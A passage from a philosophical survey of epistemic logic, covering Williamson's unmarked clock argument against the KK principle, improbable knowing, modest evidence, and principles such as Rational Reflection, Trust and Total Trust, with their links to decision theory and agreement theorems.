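The clock also violates Miller's principle. At 4:00, the evidential probability that the time is 4:10 is 1/21. It would also be 1/21 at any later open time, but 0 at 3:59 or earlier. So if the observer supposes that the probability is 1/21, she can narrow the time down to the eleven positions from 4:00 to 4:10. Her conditional probability for 4:10 is therefore 1/11, but Miller's principle requires 1/21.

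In an appendix, Williamson shows that Miller's principle holds for evidential probability if and only if the sets of worlds open at each world form a partition, assuming that the frame is finite, every world is open at itself and the prior gives every world positive weight. The principle therefore fails when KK fails, and also when someone does not know something and does not know that she does not know it.

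The principle requires transitivity. Suppose x is open at w and y is open at x. Since y is open at x, the probability at x of being at y is some number b above 0. The statement "the probability of being at y is b" is true at x, so it is compatible with the evidence at w. By Miller's principle, the probability at w of being at y, given that statement, is b. Since b is above 0, y must be open at w.

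Miller's principle also requires symmetry. Suppose y is open at x but x is not open at y, and let E be true at exactly the worlds open at y. By transitivity, E has probability 1 at each of those worlds. At x its probability is some number a strictly between 0 and 1, because E is true at y and false at x. Since E never has probability a at a world where it is true, the probability at x of E, conditional on E having probability a, is 0, but Miller's principle requires it to be a.

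Justified belief can be false, so a world need not be open at itself. Williamson proves a weaker condition for this case. The frame with worlds s, t1 and t2, where the agent at s was wrongly certain of being introspective, meets this condition. Williamson's condition agrees with Samet's characterisation, which is reassuring because the two proofs use quite different methods.

### Long lists and hard choices

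Improbable knowing would explain a puzzle about long arguments. A historian carefully checks 500 facts and, by ordinary standards, knows each of them. If competent deduction from known premises yields knowledge, she can also know their conjunction. But experience with such lists makes it nearly certain that at least one item is wrong, so many people deny that she knows the conjunction.

Williamson models each fact as having a level from 0 to 2k. The fact holds at any level above 0, and the historian cannot rule out levels within k of the actual one. If k = 99 and all 500 facts are at the top level, 198, then for each fact she cannot rule out the 100 levels from 99 to 198. She would know the fact at all of these levels except 99, where she could not rule out level 0. So the probability that she knows any given fact is 0.99. The levels are independent, so the probability that she knows all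 500 is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.007. She does know the conjunction, but it is very improbable on her evidence that she does. Williamson suggests that people mistake this improbability for ignorance.

At 4:00, the clock observer gives probability 20/21 to "the time is between 3:50 and 4:10, and I don't know that it is". If a probability above 0.95 were enough to justify a belief, she would be justified in believing this absurd conjunction. Williamson concludes that high probability short of 1 is not enough to justify a belief. Wójcik (2025), in *From Potential to Actual Knowledge*, takes the same result as a reason to seek a logic in which improbable knowledge cannot occur.

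This makes choices awkward too. Suppose it is rational for Hamlet to act if and only if he knows p. He does know p, but his evidence makes it almost certain that he doesn't. Williamson holds that acting is rational, and that if Hamlet fails to act, he has a good excuse but no justification. Wójcik thinks the case leaves open what Hamlet should do. Williamson's verdict follows from how he set up the case, but Hamlet could not recognise it as correct advice.

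### Could evidence be something other than knowledge?

Denying that evidence is everything one knows does little to block the argument. Suppose the observer's evidence has its own margin of error, so that it leaves open every position within h* steps of the actual one. She still knows the interval claim at only one of these positions, so the probability that she knows it is 1/(2h* + 1). Only evidence that picked out the exact position would raise this probability to 1.

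Williamson also applies the argument to rational belief. If the limits on what an agent can rationally believe have the same structure as the limits on what she can know, she can rationally believe something while her evidence makes it almost certain that believing it is not rational. So a critic who thinks that knowledge matters less than rational belief faces the same problem.

### What the observer sees

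Other critics object to the description of the clock. Williamson reports that Earl Conee and Richard Feldman assumed that positions look the same to the observer if she cannot tell them apart. He replies that they might look different in ways she cannot detect. Conee and Feldman also complained that he had not properly stated what she knows, and suggested that she would say the hand points "somewhere in there". Williamson asks us to use sentences such as "the time is between 3:55 and 4:05", whose meaning does not depend on where she is looking. This seems fair, because she can pick out the right interval with "in there" without knowing which interval it is.

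McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, makes a more serious objection to this reading of the case. Looking at a clock is a kind of measurement, and measurements can be wrong. Suppose the dial has 60 positions, the hand is at 23, and the observer's reading is 21 with a maximum error of 2. She then knows that the hand is between 19 and 23, an interval centred on her reading. Williamson centres it on the hand. McCutcheon concludes that his model fits only observers whose readings are in fact perfect but who do not realise it. (McCutcheon's main targets are David Christensen and Adam Elga, who used the clock to examine deference to rational credences.)

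If McCutcheon is right and the observer knows her reading, KK still holds. In every world where she reads 21, the same five positions are compatible with what she knows, so those worlds form a cell.

In Williamson's more elaborate model, the hand has both a real and an apparent position, and the observer knows the apparent one exactly. If the two differ by e steps, she knows only that the real position is within h + e steps of the apparent one. Suppose again that h = 10 and the hand appears to be at 4:00. If it is really at 4:00, she knows that the time is between 3:50 and 4:10. If it is really at 4:03, she knows only that the time is between 3:47 and 4:13. So she knows that the time is between 3:50 and 4:10 only if the hand is really at 4:00, and the probability that she knows this is again 1/21.

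At 4:03 she still believes that the time is between 3:50 and 4:10. Her belief is true and blameless, but it is not knowledge. Philosophers call such cases *Gettier cases*, after Edmund Gettier's 1963 examples of justified true belief without knowledge. Williamson thinks the model gains some support from predicting them.

KK fails here because Williamson's rule adds e to h. Another rule would let her know that the real position is within h or e steps of the apparent one, whichever is larger. She would still never know anything false. With an error of three minutes, she would still know that the time is between 3:50 and 4:10, and she would know that she knew it. This rule makes the accessibility relation transitive, so KK always holds. Under Williamson's rule, she loses some knowledge with even a tiny error, and it is not obvious that she should.

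### Turning the whole clock

Both rules assume that the observer knows exactly how the hand appears to her. Williamson's *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* drops this assumption and replaces the particular models with a general argument. Imagine rotating an entire world, so that the real hand, its appearance and the observer's powers of discrimination all turn together. The argument makes four assumptions:

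- Rotation preserves what is open: if one world is open at another, it still is when both turn by the same angle.
- If she cannot distinguish her world from a copy rotated by some angle, she cannot distinguish it from a copy rotated by less.
- Looking at the clock lets her rule out at least one position of the hand.
- Some small rotation is too slight for her to detect.

Suppose she cannot detect a rotation of one minute. By symmetry, an observer in the rotated world could not detect a further minute. If "open at" were transitive, she could not detect a rotation of two minutes, or of any number. She could then not rule out any position, which contradicts the third assumption. So the relation is not transitive, and KK fails.

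This argument does not require a constant margin of error or equally good eyesight all round the dial. An observer may be better at telling positions apart near 12 and 6, as long as the model also includes worlds where she is better near other positions. Williamson leaves probabilities out of the argument, so it gives no figure like 1/21.

The "whichever is larger" rule is a way out only if we reject the fourth assumption. When the world turns, the apparent position turns with it, so an observer who knows the apparent position exactly can detect any turn. The disagreement is then about whether anyone knows exactly how things appear to her. Williamson finds it at least as hard to tell where a clock's hand appears to point as where it actually points.

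### Defences of the KK principle

Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker think of knowledge as a flow of information. Under normal conditions, an observer's internal state carries information about the clock because she would be in that state only if the hand were in a certain region. As Williamson reconstructs their defence of KK, this connection is itself necessary, so the same state also carries the information that she knows where the hand is, without any further introspection.

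Williamson replies that something can be normal without its being normal that it is normal, because what is normal can change. When women had only just begun to vote regularly, it was normal for them to vote, but not yet normal for this to be normal. He also argues that if knowledge depends on normal conditions, someone can gain information about the clock without gaining information about their knowledge of it.

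His other reply does not depend on what "normal" means. Being in the same internal state is transitive, so by the rotation argument, either the observer's state is the same wherever the hand points, in which case looking teaches her nothing, or it differs with every rotation, however small. On the information account, she then knows exactly which of these finely divided states she is in. Williamson compares this to blood pressure, which you have to measure to know, even though your total bodily state carries exact information about it.

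That comparison is effective against anyone who infers that a person knows her state merely because she is in it. Greco and Stalnaker could say that the observer is in a position to know her state even if she has not formed the belief. But they would then need to explain how she could form it reliably when she cannot tell the state from neighbouring ones.

Das and Salow (2018), in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, try to explain how she forms the belief. On their account, people learn about their attitudes by thinking about the world, much as in Evans's example of the third world war. Someone who knows p can base her belief that she knows p on that knowledge. A belief formed this way is bound to be true, so it counts as knowledge even on theories that define knowledge by reliability.

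A belief's reliability depends on how often beliefs with the same basis are true, and having the same basis is also a transitive relation. Williamson argues that in the clock example this relation must therefore link a belief either to all its rotated counterparts or to none. Neither option works, because an assessment of the belief's reliability should include its counterpart rotated by one degree but not the one rotated by 180 degrees. Replacing "same basis" with "similar basis" fixes this, but similarity is not transitive, so the argument for KK then fails. Das and Salow's own informal remarks often appeal to similarity, which strengthens Williamson's reply.

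Kevin Dorst defends KK by appeal to what people can sensibly say. At 4:00 the clock observer knows that the time is between 3:50 and 4:10. She doesn't know that she knows this in any world of the model, so she also knows that she lacks this higher-order knowledge. If people may assert what they know, she may say, "It's between 3:50 and 4:10, but I may not know that", which sounds terrible. Dorst argues that failures of KK would also let people assert conditionals such as "if I don't know it, it's between 3:50 and 4:10". If KK is true, nobody can know such things, which explains why nobody says them.

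Williamson suggests a different explanation for this kind of discomfort. A speaker who does not know that she knows p has no warrant to assert that she knows it, and doubts at higher levels tend to spread to lower ones. This may explain why her remark undermines itself in conversation, but it is less clear why the remark would sound wrong even to someone who has followed the argument about the clock. Dorst's objection concerns what the model implies about assertion, not its geometry, so the rotation argument does not address it.

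Goodman and Salow's *Taking a Chance on KK* (2018) examines how a defender of KK could answer a separate argument, based on knowledge of chances, against the principle.

### More than one kind of knowledge

The models use a single notion of knowledge for what the observer knows about the clock and what the observer knows about their own knowledge. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, think Williamson's original argument against KK fails because it treats different forms of knowledge as one. Eyesight has a margin of error, but knowledge gained by reflecting on what one has seen need not have the same margin.

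Cresto (2012), in *A Defense of Temperate Epistemic Transparency*, uses a hierarchy of languages, each with its own operators for knowledge and probability. Cresto argues that if the agent's knowledge and probabilities cohere across levels, something close to KK follows for successive knowledge operators, and the relation between worlds need not be transitive. Cresto presents this as a norm for ideally responsible agents and does not claim that people satisfy it, so it is compatible with Williamson's description of what people with ordinary eyesight know. But the clock observer has made no mistake, so it is hard to see how she has been irresponsible.

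Wójcik distinguishes potential from actual knowledge. An agent potentially knows φ if, for example, she could discover it by carrying out a procedure. Wójcik thinks KK is acceptable for potential knowledge and proves that it rules out improbable knowing. In a finite uniform model where "open at" is transitive and every world is open at itself, an agent potentially knows φ if and only if the probability that she potentially knows φ is 1.

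Actual knowledge also requires *awareness*, which Wójcik models as a list, for each world, of the sentences the agent has in mind. The list need not include the consequences of those sentences, so an agent need not know every logical consequence of what she knows. For example, she can know that if it rained the match was cancelled, without knowing that if the match was not cancelled it did not rain. Wójcik then proves the same result for actual knowledge, provided that at every open world the agent remains aware of everything she is aware of at the actual one.

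These theorems are correct, but they assume what Williamson denies. His argument applies to what the observer is *in a position* to know by looking, so calling her knowledge "potential" does not make the relation transitive. If the procedure could include walking up to the clock, her potential knowledge would go beyond her present evidence, so evidential probability should not be conditioned on it. The condition on awareness amounts to another introspection principle, that whenever she is aware of a sentence, she knows she is aware of it. Wójcik's framework is more useful as a treatment of agents with limited logical ability than as an answer to the clock example.

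### From knowledge to credence

Williamson's clock example is part of a wider attack on *luminosity*, the idea that whenever one is in a certain state, one is in a position to know it. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) objects that the attack succeeds only if one's beliefs about a state can fail entirely to match it, even after ideal reflection, which no defender of luminosity would grant. Many other critics reject the premise that knowledge requires a margin of error. In *Are We Luminous?*, Srinivasan (2013) defends that premise against them.

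Berker's objection is weak when applied to the position of a clock hand, since nobody thinks reflection guarantees true beliefs about that. It is stronger when applied to states of mind such as credences. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, similarly argues that the margin-for-error argument does not carry over straightforwardly to belief, even if it works against the luminosity of knowledge.

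Williamson's model with real and apparent positions illustrates the difference. The observer's beliefs depend only on how the clock hand appears, and she knows exactly how it appears, so she always knows what she believes. She does not know which of her beliefs are knowledge, because that depends on how far the hand's apparent position is from its real one. Her evidential probabilities also depend on that distance. If her credences depended only on the appearance, she could be certain of all of them while unsure what her evidence supported. If they instead matched her evidential probabilities at every world, they would vary with the hand's real position, and she would be as unsure of them as she is of the time.

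## How should an agent use a probability it cannot identify?

A juror may know that she is 80 per cent confident of a defendant's guilt and still wonder whether the testimony supports 80 per cent or only 60. Her evidence is *modest*, meaning that it leaves her uncertain which credences it supports.

Let P be the agent's own probability function and Q the one its evidence supports, whatever that is. If the agent is rational, P equals Q, but the agent may not be certain of this. Dorst points out in *Evidence* that the agent may know all its own credences and doubt only whether they are the right ones. The models are the same as before, except that a probability frame now assigns to each world the function that the evidence supports there. The evidence at a world is modest if this function gives positive probability to worlds with a different function.

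In the three-world example, the evidence is modest at every world. At x, it gives "I am at y" a probability of 1/2, but at y it would give that claim only 1/3. The agent at x finds x and y equally probable, so it cannot identify Q and adopt it. It does have opinions about Q, though, and several philosophers have tried to say how those should constrain its other opinions.

### A ticket that can only lose

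Offer the agent a ticket that costs 0.40 and pays 1 if it is at y.

| World | Probability of y on the evidence | Does the agent buy? | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/2 | Yes | −0.40 |
| y | 1/3 | No | 0 |
| z | 1/2 | Yes | −0.40 |

An agent that acts on its evidence buys the ticket only where y is false. Under the uniform prior, its expected loss is 2/3 of 0.40, or about 0.27. An agent that ignored the evidence would keep its prior probability of 1/3 for y, refuse the ticket everywhere, and lose nothing.

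The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1967 that this cannot happen, because free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation. His proof assumes that the worlds divide into cells and that the agent learns which cell C it is in. It then takes whichever option O has the highest expected value given C. For any fixed option O*,

Σ Prior(C) · max E[O given C] ≥ Σ Prior(C) · E[O* given C] = E[O*],

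where the sums run over the cells and the maximum is over the options. Using the evidence is therefore at least as good in expectation as settling on O* in advance. But an agent that learns its cell has no doubt about what its evidence supports, so Good's assumption excludes modest evidence.

In the three-world example, the proof fails at y. The agent at x values the ticket at 0.50 because it might be at y, where the ticket pays, and the agent at z also counts on a win at y. But at y the agent would have different evidence and would not buy the ticket. If the evidence divided the worlds into cells, an agent that could not rule out y at x would have the same evidence at y, so it would buy the ticket there too and collect the payout.

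At x, the agent can see the problem. By its own credences, buying the ticket is worth 0.10 and refusing it is worth 0, but the policy of doing whatever its evidence supports is worth −0.20. This is because the agent gives probability 1/2 to being at x, where the policy loses 0.40, and 1/2 to being at y, where the policy loses nothing. Like the earlier betting arguments, this one also requires that the agent cannot infer its evidence from its own behaviour.

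An agent who follows the evidence can even be certain to lose. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, uses a twelve-position version of Williamson's clock, with a margin of error of one position. On the evidence, the probability that the hand is at an odd number is 1/3 when it is at one and 2/3 when it is not, so an agent who must bet for or against an odd number at even odds always loses by following the evidence.

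### Reflection and New Reflection

David Christensen's principle of *Rational Reflection* says that P(φ | Q(φ) = r) = r, meaning that one should have credence r in φ on the supposition that the evidence supports credence r in φ. This is Miller's principle with the agent's own credences replaced by those the evidence supports, and Samet's theorems apply to it unchanged. An agent whose evidence satisfies Rational Reflection at every world must be certain that its evidence is not modest.

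An example from Dorst shows why. You and Imani share your evidence, and one of you has the credences it supports. Imani is certain that she is the one, while you give this probability 1/2. Now suppose that the evidence supports a credence of exactly 1/2 that Imani is the one. Under Rational Reflection, you should keep your credence at 1/2. But only you have that credence, so on this supposition you are the one, and your credence that Imani is the one should be 0. Learning what your evidence supports can give you information that the evidence did not contain.

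Elga's *New Reflection* takes this extra information into account. If q is a particular probability function,

P(φ | Q = q) = q(φ | Q = q).

Your credences on the supposition that q is the function your evidence supports should equal those q would give after learning that fact. This principle permits any amount of modesty. It also permits the losing ticket case, because the evidence supports a different function in each of the three worlds, so learning which function it supports identifies the world. Both sides of the equation then give every sentence the same probability, either 0 or 1.

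In a worse case from Dorst, Sybil and Phan share their evidence, and both know that exactly one of them has the credences it supports. Sybil is 90 per cent confident that Phan is the one with the supported credences, and Phan is 90 per cent confident that Sybil is. They would agree about everything once they learned which of them that was, so New Reflection holds. Yet both can work out that their evidence supports a credence of 0.9 in the wrong answer. Requiring averaging as well would not help an onlooker. If she thinks the two are equally likely to be right, she expects the evidence to support a credence of 1/2 in each, which is the credence she already has.

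### Trust

Dorst's remedy is to replace exact values with lower bounds. The simplest version of *Trust* is

P(φ | Q(φ) ≥ t) ≥ t.

An agent should have at least credence t in φ on the supposition that the evidence supports φ to at least degree t. The full principle also covers conditional probabilities, requiring that P(φ | ψ and Q(φ | ψ) ≥ t) ≥ t.

The change matters because learning an exact value can count against φ. If the evidence supports higher credences in φ where φ is true, then learning that Q(φ) is at least 0.5 should never count against φ. Learning that it is exactly 0.5 also rules out the worlds where it is higher, which may be the worlds where φ is true, as they are in Imani's case.

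The example of Ann's alarm shows that Trust permits modesty. Ann's evidence gives "the alarm is ringing" probability 1 when the alarm rings and 1/2 when it is silent. In the silent world she violates Rational Reflection, because if she supposes that her evidence supports exactly 1/2, she becomes certain that the alarm is silent. But she still obeys Trust. Her evidence supports at least 1/2 in both worlds, so supposing this leaves her credence at 1/2. If she supposes that her evidence supports any higher value, she becomes certain that the alarm is ringing.

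The three-world example violates Trust. The evidence gives y a probability of at least 1/2 only at x and z, so y has probability 0 conditional on the evidence giving it at least 1/2.

Dorst proves that Trust is equivalent to two principles together, *Reaction* and *Reliance*, which he compares to a map and a compass. Reaction says that if, supposing ψ, you are certain that the credence your evidence supports in φ given ψ is in some range, your own credence in φ given ψ should be in that range too. Reliance says that, whatever else you are supposing, learning that the evidence supports φ to at least a given degree should never lower your credence in φ. Sybil and Phan satisfy Reaction but not Reliance, because if Sybil learned that the evidence strongly supported Phan's being the one, she would conclude that it was not him.

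Trust also limits how far your credence can depart from what you think your evidence supports. If you are at least 0.9 confident that your evidence supports a credence of at least 0.9 in φ, your own credence in φ must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Similarly, if your credence in φ is 0.1, you can be at most 0.5 confident that your evidence supports a credence of 0.2 or more.

This has a drawback, as Dorst acknowledges. Trust implies that if the evidence makes φ certain, it also makes it certain that the evidence makes φ certain. If rational certainty coincides with what one is in a position to know, the KK principle follows, and Williamson's description of the clock must be wrong. Dorst accepts this result, but someone who finds the clock convincing can instead reject Trust and conclude that following one's evidence is sometimes a bad policy, since no principle of rationality can correct weak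 eyesight.

### Total Trust

Dorst conjectured that Trust was exactly what an agent needs to prefer acting on its evidence in every decision. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) refutes the conjecture with a computer-assisted counterexample. In it, an agent can take a bet that pays 29 at the first of three worlds, loses 3 at the second and loses 13 at the third.

| Probability function | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected value of the bet |
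|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| The one the evidence supports at world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| The one the evidence supports at world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| The one the evidence supports at world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The agent is certain that the evidence favours the bet, but it expects to lose by taking it. It still satisfies every instance of Trust, because Trust is only about the probabilities of sentences, which are either true or false, and this bet has three different payoffs.

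*Total Trust* extends the principle to estimates of any quantity X:

E_P[X | E_Q[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

Here E_P[X] is the agent's expected value for X, and E_Q[X] is the expected value that the evidence supports. The agent's estimate of X should be at least t on the supposition that the evidence supports an estimate of at least t. If X is 1 when φ is true and 0 otherwise, this is the simple version of Trust.

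Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies Total Trust if and only if, in every decision, it expects acting on the credences its evidence supports to be at least as good as any option it could pick for itself. To show that this condition requires Total Trust, suppose Total Trust fails. Then for some X and t, the agent's estimate of X, given that the evidence supports an estimate of at least t, is below t. Suppose the agent can choose between X and a sure amount just under t. If the sure amount is close enough to t, following the evidence means taking X exactly when the evidence supports an estimate of at least t. The agent expects X to be worth less than the sure amount in those cases, and it gets the sure amount in all others, so it expects to do better by taking the sure amount from the start.

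The principle allows modesty at every world. Suppose the agent thinks two worlds are equally likely, and the evidence gives the actual world probability 0.9 if it is the first and 0.8 if it is the second. The evidence never makes it certain which world is actual, but following it always brings the agent closer to the truth by raising its probability for the actual world above 0.5.

The table compares the four principles.

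| Principle | Ann's alarm | Three worlds | Sybil and Phan | The bet with three payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Reflection | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| New Reflection | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Trust | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Total Trust | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

Total Trust can also be stated in terms of accuracy, without mentioning decisions. Dorst and colleagues show that it holds exactly when the agent expects the estimates its evidence supports to be at least as accurate as its own on every *strictly proper* measure of accuracy. A measure is strictly proper if each probability function's own estimates have the best expected score, as calculated with that function. The condition must cover every such measure because an agent can expect the estimates its evidence supports to be more accurate than its own on the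 popular Brier score, which squares the distance between a credence and the truth, and still violate both Trust and New Reflection.

The theorem does not require Q to be evidence, so it also applies to advisers. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study when a person should delegate decisions to an AI agent. If the two have the same values, the person should be willing to delegate every decision only if she totally trusts the agent's beliefs. If their values may differ, the requirement is close to perfect alignment, because learning the agent's beliefs and values would have to lead her to share its preferences. The proof of that result assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, so it does not cover an agent without introspection. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a person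 has credence 0.5 in rain and is sure that the agent's credence will be 0.6 if it is going to rain and 0.4 if it is not. She should let the agent handle any bet on rain, although she would want to bet much more boldly than it does once she knew its credence.

### When free evidence never hurts

The economist John Geanakoplos was effectively the first to study when Good's conclusion holds for modest evidence, in 1989. He considered agents that start with one prior and condition it on the worlds their evidence leaves open. Dorst later found that Trust picks out the same structures. They meet three conditions:

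- *Transitivity*: the same condition that the KK principle requires.
- *Shift-reflexivity*: any world that is open somewhere is open at itself.
- *Shift-nesting*: if u and v are both open at some world, then either one of them leaves open everything the other does, or they leave open no world in common.

Ann's alarm meets all three conditions. If someone offers her a ticket on "the alarm is ringing" for 0.80, she buys it only when the alarm rings, so with a uniform prior her expected profit is 0.10. Without the evidence she would have refused the ticket. The three-world example meets only the second condition. Transitivity fails because y is open at x and z is open at y, but z is not open at x. The other condition fails too, because x and z are both open at y, and y is open at both of them, but each also leaves open a world that the other excludes.

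Nesting is the most contentious condition. Ann, as before, can recognise a genuine painting but cannot tell that a fake is fake. This is harmless with one painting. Suppose she now has two independent paintings, with all four combinations equally likely beforehand. If both are fake, she leaves all four open. If only one is genuine, she leaves open the actual combination and the one where both are genuine. The structure is transitive, and every world is open at itself, but it is not nested, because the two mixed cases share an open world while each also leaves open a world that the other rules out.

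A bet can exploit this. It pays her 0.90 if exactly one painting is genuine, but she loses 1.10 if both are and 0.10 if neither is. If both are fake, the bet's expected value on her evidence is 0.15, so she accepts. She refuses if exactly one is genuine, because the expected value is then −0.10, and if both are, because she knows she would lose 1.10. She therefore accepts only when she will lose 0.10. If she had ignored the paintings and always taken the bet, her expected profit would have been 0.15.

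Williamson and Nilanjan Das use structures of this kind against nesting. Dorst replies that the model leaves out too much about how robust the person's certainties are. When both paintings are genuine, she is certain of both facts, but there should also be a fact about which certainty she would keep if she learned that one of them was false. We can restore nesting by dividing that case according to which certainty she would keep. Dorst shows that a defender of Trust can describe the case differently, but he gives no independent reason to think that the person's eyesight works that way.

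Another way to avoid the problem does not require nesting. If the probabilities at different worlds need not come from conditioning a single prior, they can change while the same worlds stay open. Suppose that when both paintings are fake, the evidence gives probability 2/5 to both being genuine and 1/5 to each of the other combinations, and that the probabilities at the other worlds are unchanged. The bet now looks bad at every world.

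Dorst and colleagues give a general test for such frames. Each function the evidence might support must be a weighted average of two things: the same function updated on the fact that it is the supported one, and the other functions it leaves open. The agent's own function must also be an average of the functions that the agent thinks the evidence might support. The revised painting numbers pass. When both paintings are fake, the function is 1/5 of certainty that both are fake plus 2/5 of each mixed case's function. The three-world function at x fails because it excludes z and so can give no weight to the function at y. The average could then only be certainty of x, which the function at x is not.

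### Agreeing to disagree

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their credences in φ are *common knowledge* (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), then the credences are equal. His proof, like Good's, assumes that each person's knowledge divides the worlds into cells.

Samet showed in 1990 that this result holds without negative introspection, as long as what people know is true and they know that they know it, as in Ann's case.

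The proof for a finite frame starts with the set M of worlds that common knowledge leaves open. Suppose that one person's credence in φ is r throughout M. We group two worlds in M together if the same worlds are open to her at both. If the set of worlds open to her at some world contains no smaller such set, it is a single group, and φ has prior probability r in it. A larger set consists of its own group (the worlds at which exactly that set is open to her) and some groups from smaller sets. Since φ has probability r in the whole set and in each of those smaller groups, it also has probability r in the remaining group. Working upwards, we find that φ has prior probability r in every group, and so in M. If the other person's credence is s, the same argument gives φ prior probability s in M. They share a prior, so r = s.

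The argument needs positive introspection, since without it the larger sets would not divide into separate groups. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, 1, 2 and 3. At worlds 1 and 2, a person considers only worlds 1 and 2 possible, and at world 3 she considers only worlds 2 and 3 possible. Her credence that she is at world 2 is therefore 1/2 at every world, while someone with no information has credence 1/3 at every world. They disagree even though they started from the same prior and both credences are common knowledge. Positive introspection fails at world 3, where she knows that she is not at world 1 but does not know that she knows it.

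The agreement result therefore holds under weaker conditions on people's evidence than Good's theorem does. The case of the two paintings satisfies Samet's conditions, so two such viewers would have to have equal credences in φ if those credences were common knowledge, even though a viewer might do better to ignore what she sees.

### Would an ideally rational agent have modest evidence?

Dorst's main argument for modesty concerns disagreement. You and a colleague, Disa, look at two spoons of similar length. You are 0.7 confident that the top one is longer, which is what your shared evidence supports. Then you learn that Disa is less confident. Most philosophers think that you should lower your confidence somewhat. But suppose you had been certain that the evidence supported 0.7. Disa has only that evidence to go on, so you could only conclude that she had misjudged it, and you would have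 no reason to change your confidence.

Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that this point applies to ideal agents as well as fallible people. Deciding how strongly some data support a theory involves weighing the theory's simplicity against its fit with the data, and unlimited memory and computing speed would not be enough for an agent to work out exactly how much weight each deserves. An ideal agent might also be unsure what its evidence is. If evidence is what one knows, an agent can mistake a false belief for part of its evidence without having any reason to suspect the error.

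In *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, Skipper defends the opposite view and tries to explain cases like Disa's without modesty. Skipper's example is Miss Modest, who rationally believes that she is more intelligent than average and then reads that most people overrate themselves. She may be unsure what her *first-order* evidence supports, which is the evidence that bears directly on her intelligence, such as test scores. But she can be certain what her *total* evidence supports, because it already takes account of her doubts about her own judgment. Her credence should equal the credence she expects the first-order evidence to support. If she thinks this is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9, her credence should be 0.85. If reading about the bias changes the candidates to 0.2 and 0.3, it should fall to 0.25. She can therefore respond to the new information without being unsure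 at any point what she ought to believe.

This description of Miss Modest is attractive, but it assumes that the first-order evidence supports a definite credence by itself. Hedden and Dorst argue that evidence does not divide into first-order and higher-order parts in this way. Suppose you find wood shavings on Roger's office floor and are unsure how strongly they support the claim that he carves wood there. Learning that they support it strongly should make you more confident that he does. If A raises the probability of B, then B raises the probability of A, so learning that Roger carves wood there should make you more confident that the shavings were strong evidence. An ordinary fact about Roger is therefore also evidence about your evidence. Skipper allows a single fact to play both roles, but the proposal still needs a way to separate the first-order part of what that fact supports.

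An agent who knows her own credence can still doubt that it is rational. In *A modesty proposal*, Carr (2019) imagines Jane, an ideally rational agent with credence 0.5 in some hypothesis. A reliable friend tells her that her tea almost certainly contained a drug that makes people's credences too high or too low without their noticing. In fact it did not. Jane has no more reason to raise her credence than to lower it, so she leaves it at 0.5. But if 0.7 had been the right credence before the warning, it would still have been right afterward, for the same reason. So even after allowing for the drug, Jane cannot be sure that she is rational. Skipper would have to say that her total evidence settles whether she is, and it is hard to see how it could.

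Carr also explains why modesty is awkward for *accuracy-first* epistemology, which derives the rules of rational belief from the pursuit of accurate credences. An ideal agent that knows how to measure accuracy and which decision rule to follow can apparently deduce which starting credences are rational, so it has no room for doubt about them. An argument from Miriam Schoenfield counts against doubt about what the evidence is. Among plans that assign a credence function to each body of evidence one might receive, the most accurate plan conditions on the claim that this is one's total evidence, rather than on the evidence itself. In the three-world example, the agent has the evidence "x or y" only at x, so the best plan is to become certain of x on receiving it. An agent that carried out this plan would never have modest evidence or buy the losing ticket.

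We cannot expect the agent at x to carry it out, since the agent cannot tell that "x or y" is all the evidence it has. Carr also thinks the problem lies in how these arguments represent an agent's options. Carr thinks accuracy-first epistemology can allow uncertainty about one's evidence if it represents those options differently, but that it may be unable to allow uncertainty about which starting credences or updating rules are rational.

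### Believing against one's view of the evidence

*Epistemic akrasia* is a conflict between a person's beliefs and her opinion of what she ought to believe. For example, it sounds irrational to say "It will rain, but my evidence doesn't support that." According to Skipper, a person avoids akrasia only if she satisfies averaging, which means that her credence equals the credence she expects her evidence to support. Nobody with modest evidence can do this consistently, and this is Skipper's main argument that rational agents have no modest evidence.

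Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, accepts the connection between modesty and akrasia but draws the opposite conclusion, that some akrasia can be rational because modesty can be. He models his own confidence in the paper's thesis. The evidence supports a credence of 0.7, but he gives probability 1/4 to the possibility that it supports only 0.6. He therefore expects it to support 0.675, so his credence of 0.7 is slightly too high by his own estimate.

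A mismatch of this kind can be harmless. The functions in Dorst's model pass the averaging test for Total Trust, so he would not expect to do better in any decision by ignoring his evidence. In Ann's case, closing the gap would be a mistake. When the alarm is silent, her credence that it is ringing is 1/2, but she expects her evidence to support 3/4. Raising her credence to 3/4 would make it less accurate, because she would do so only when the alarm is silent. It would also fail to satisfy averaging. If her evidence supported credence c in the silent world, she would expect it to support c × 1 + (1 − c) × c, or 2c − c², which equals c only when c is 0 or 1. To obey averaging, Ann would have to become certain that the alarm was silent, which she cannot detect, or certain that it was ringing, which is false.

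The agent at x is akratic in a more damaging way. It gives probability 1/2 to "I am at y, and my evidence does not make that even 1/2 likely". Whenever it is at y, its evidence supports a credence in y below 1/2, so it buys the ticket only when the ticket loses. Williamson and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio accept that even such extreme mismatches can be rational.

Skipper worries that any line between tolerable and intolerable akrasia will be ad hoc. Total Trust provides a line that isn't ad hoc, because it forbids exactly those mismatches that would give the agent a reason to ignore its evidence in some decision. But limited creatures may still have evidence that violates Total Trust. If the agent's eyesight really is as the three-world example describes, it has no better credences available at x, and it would still be better off if it had never looked.

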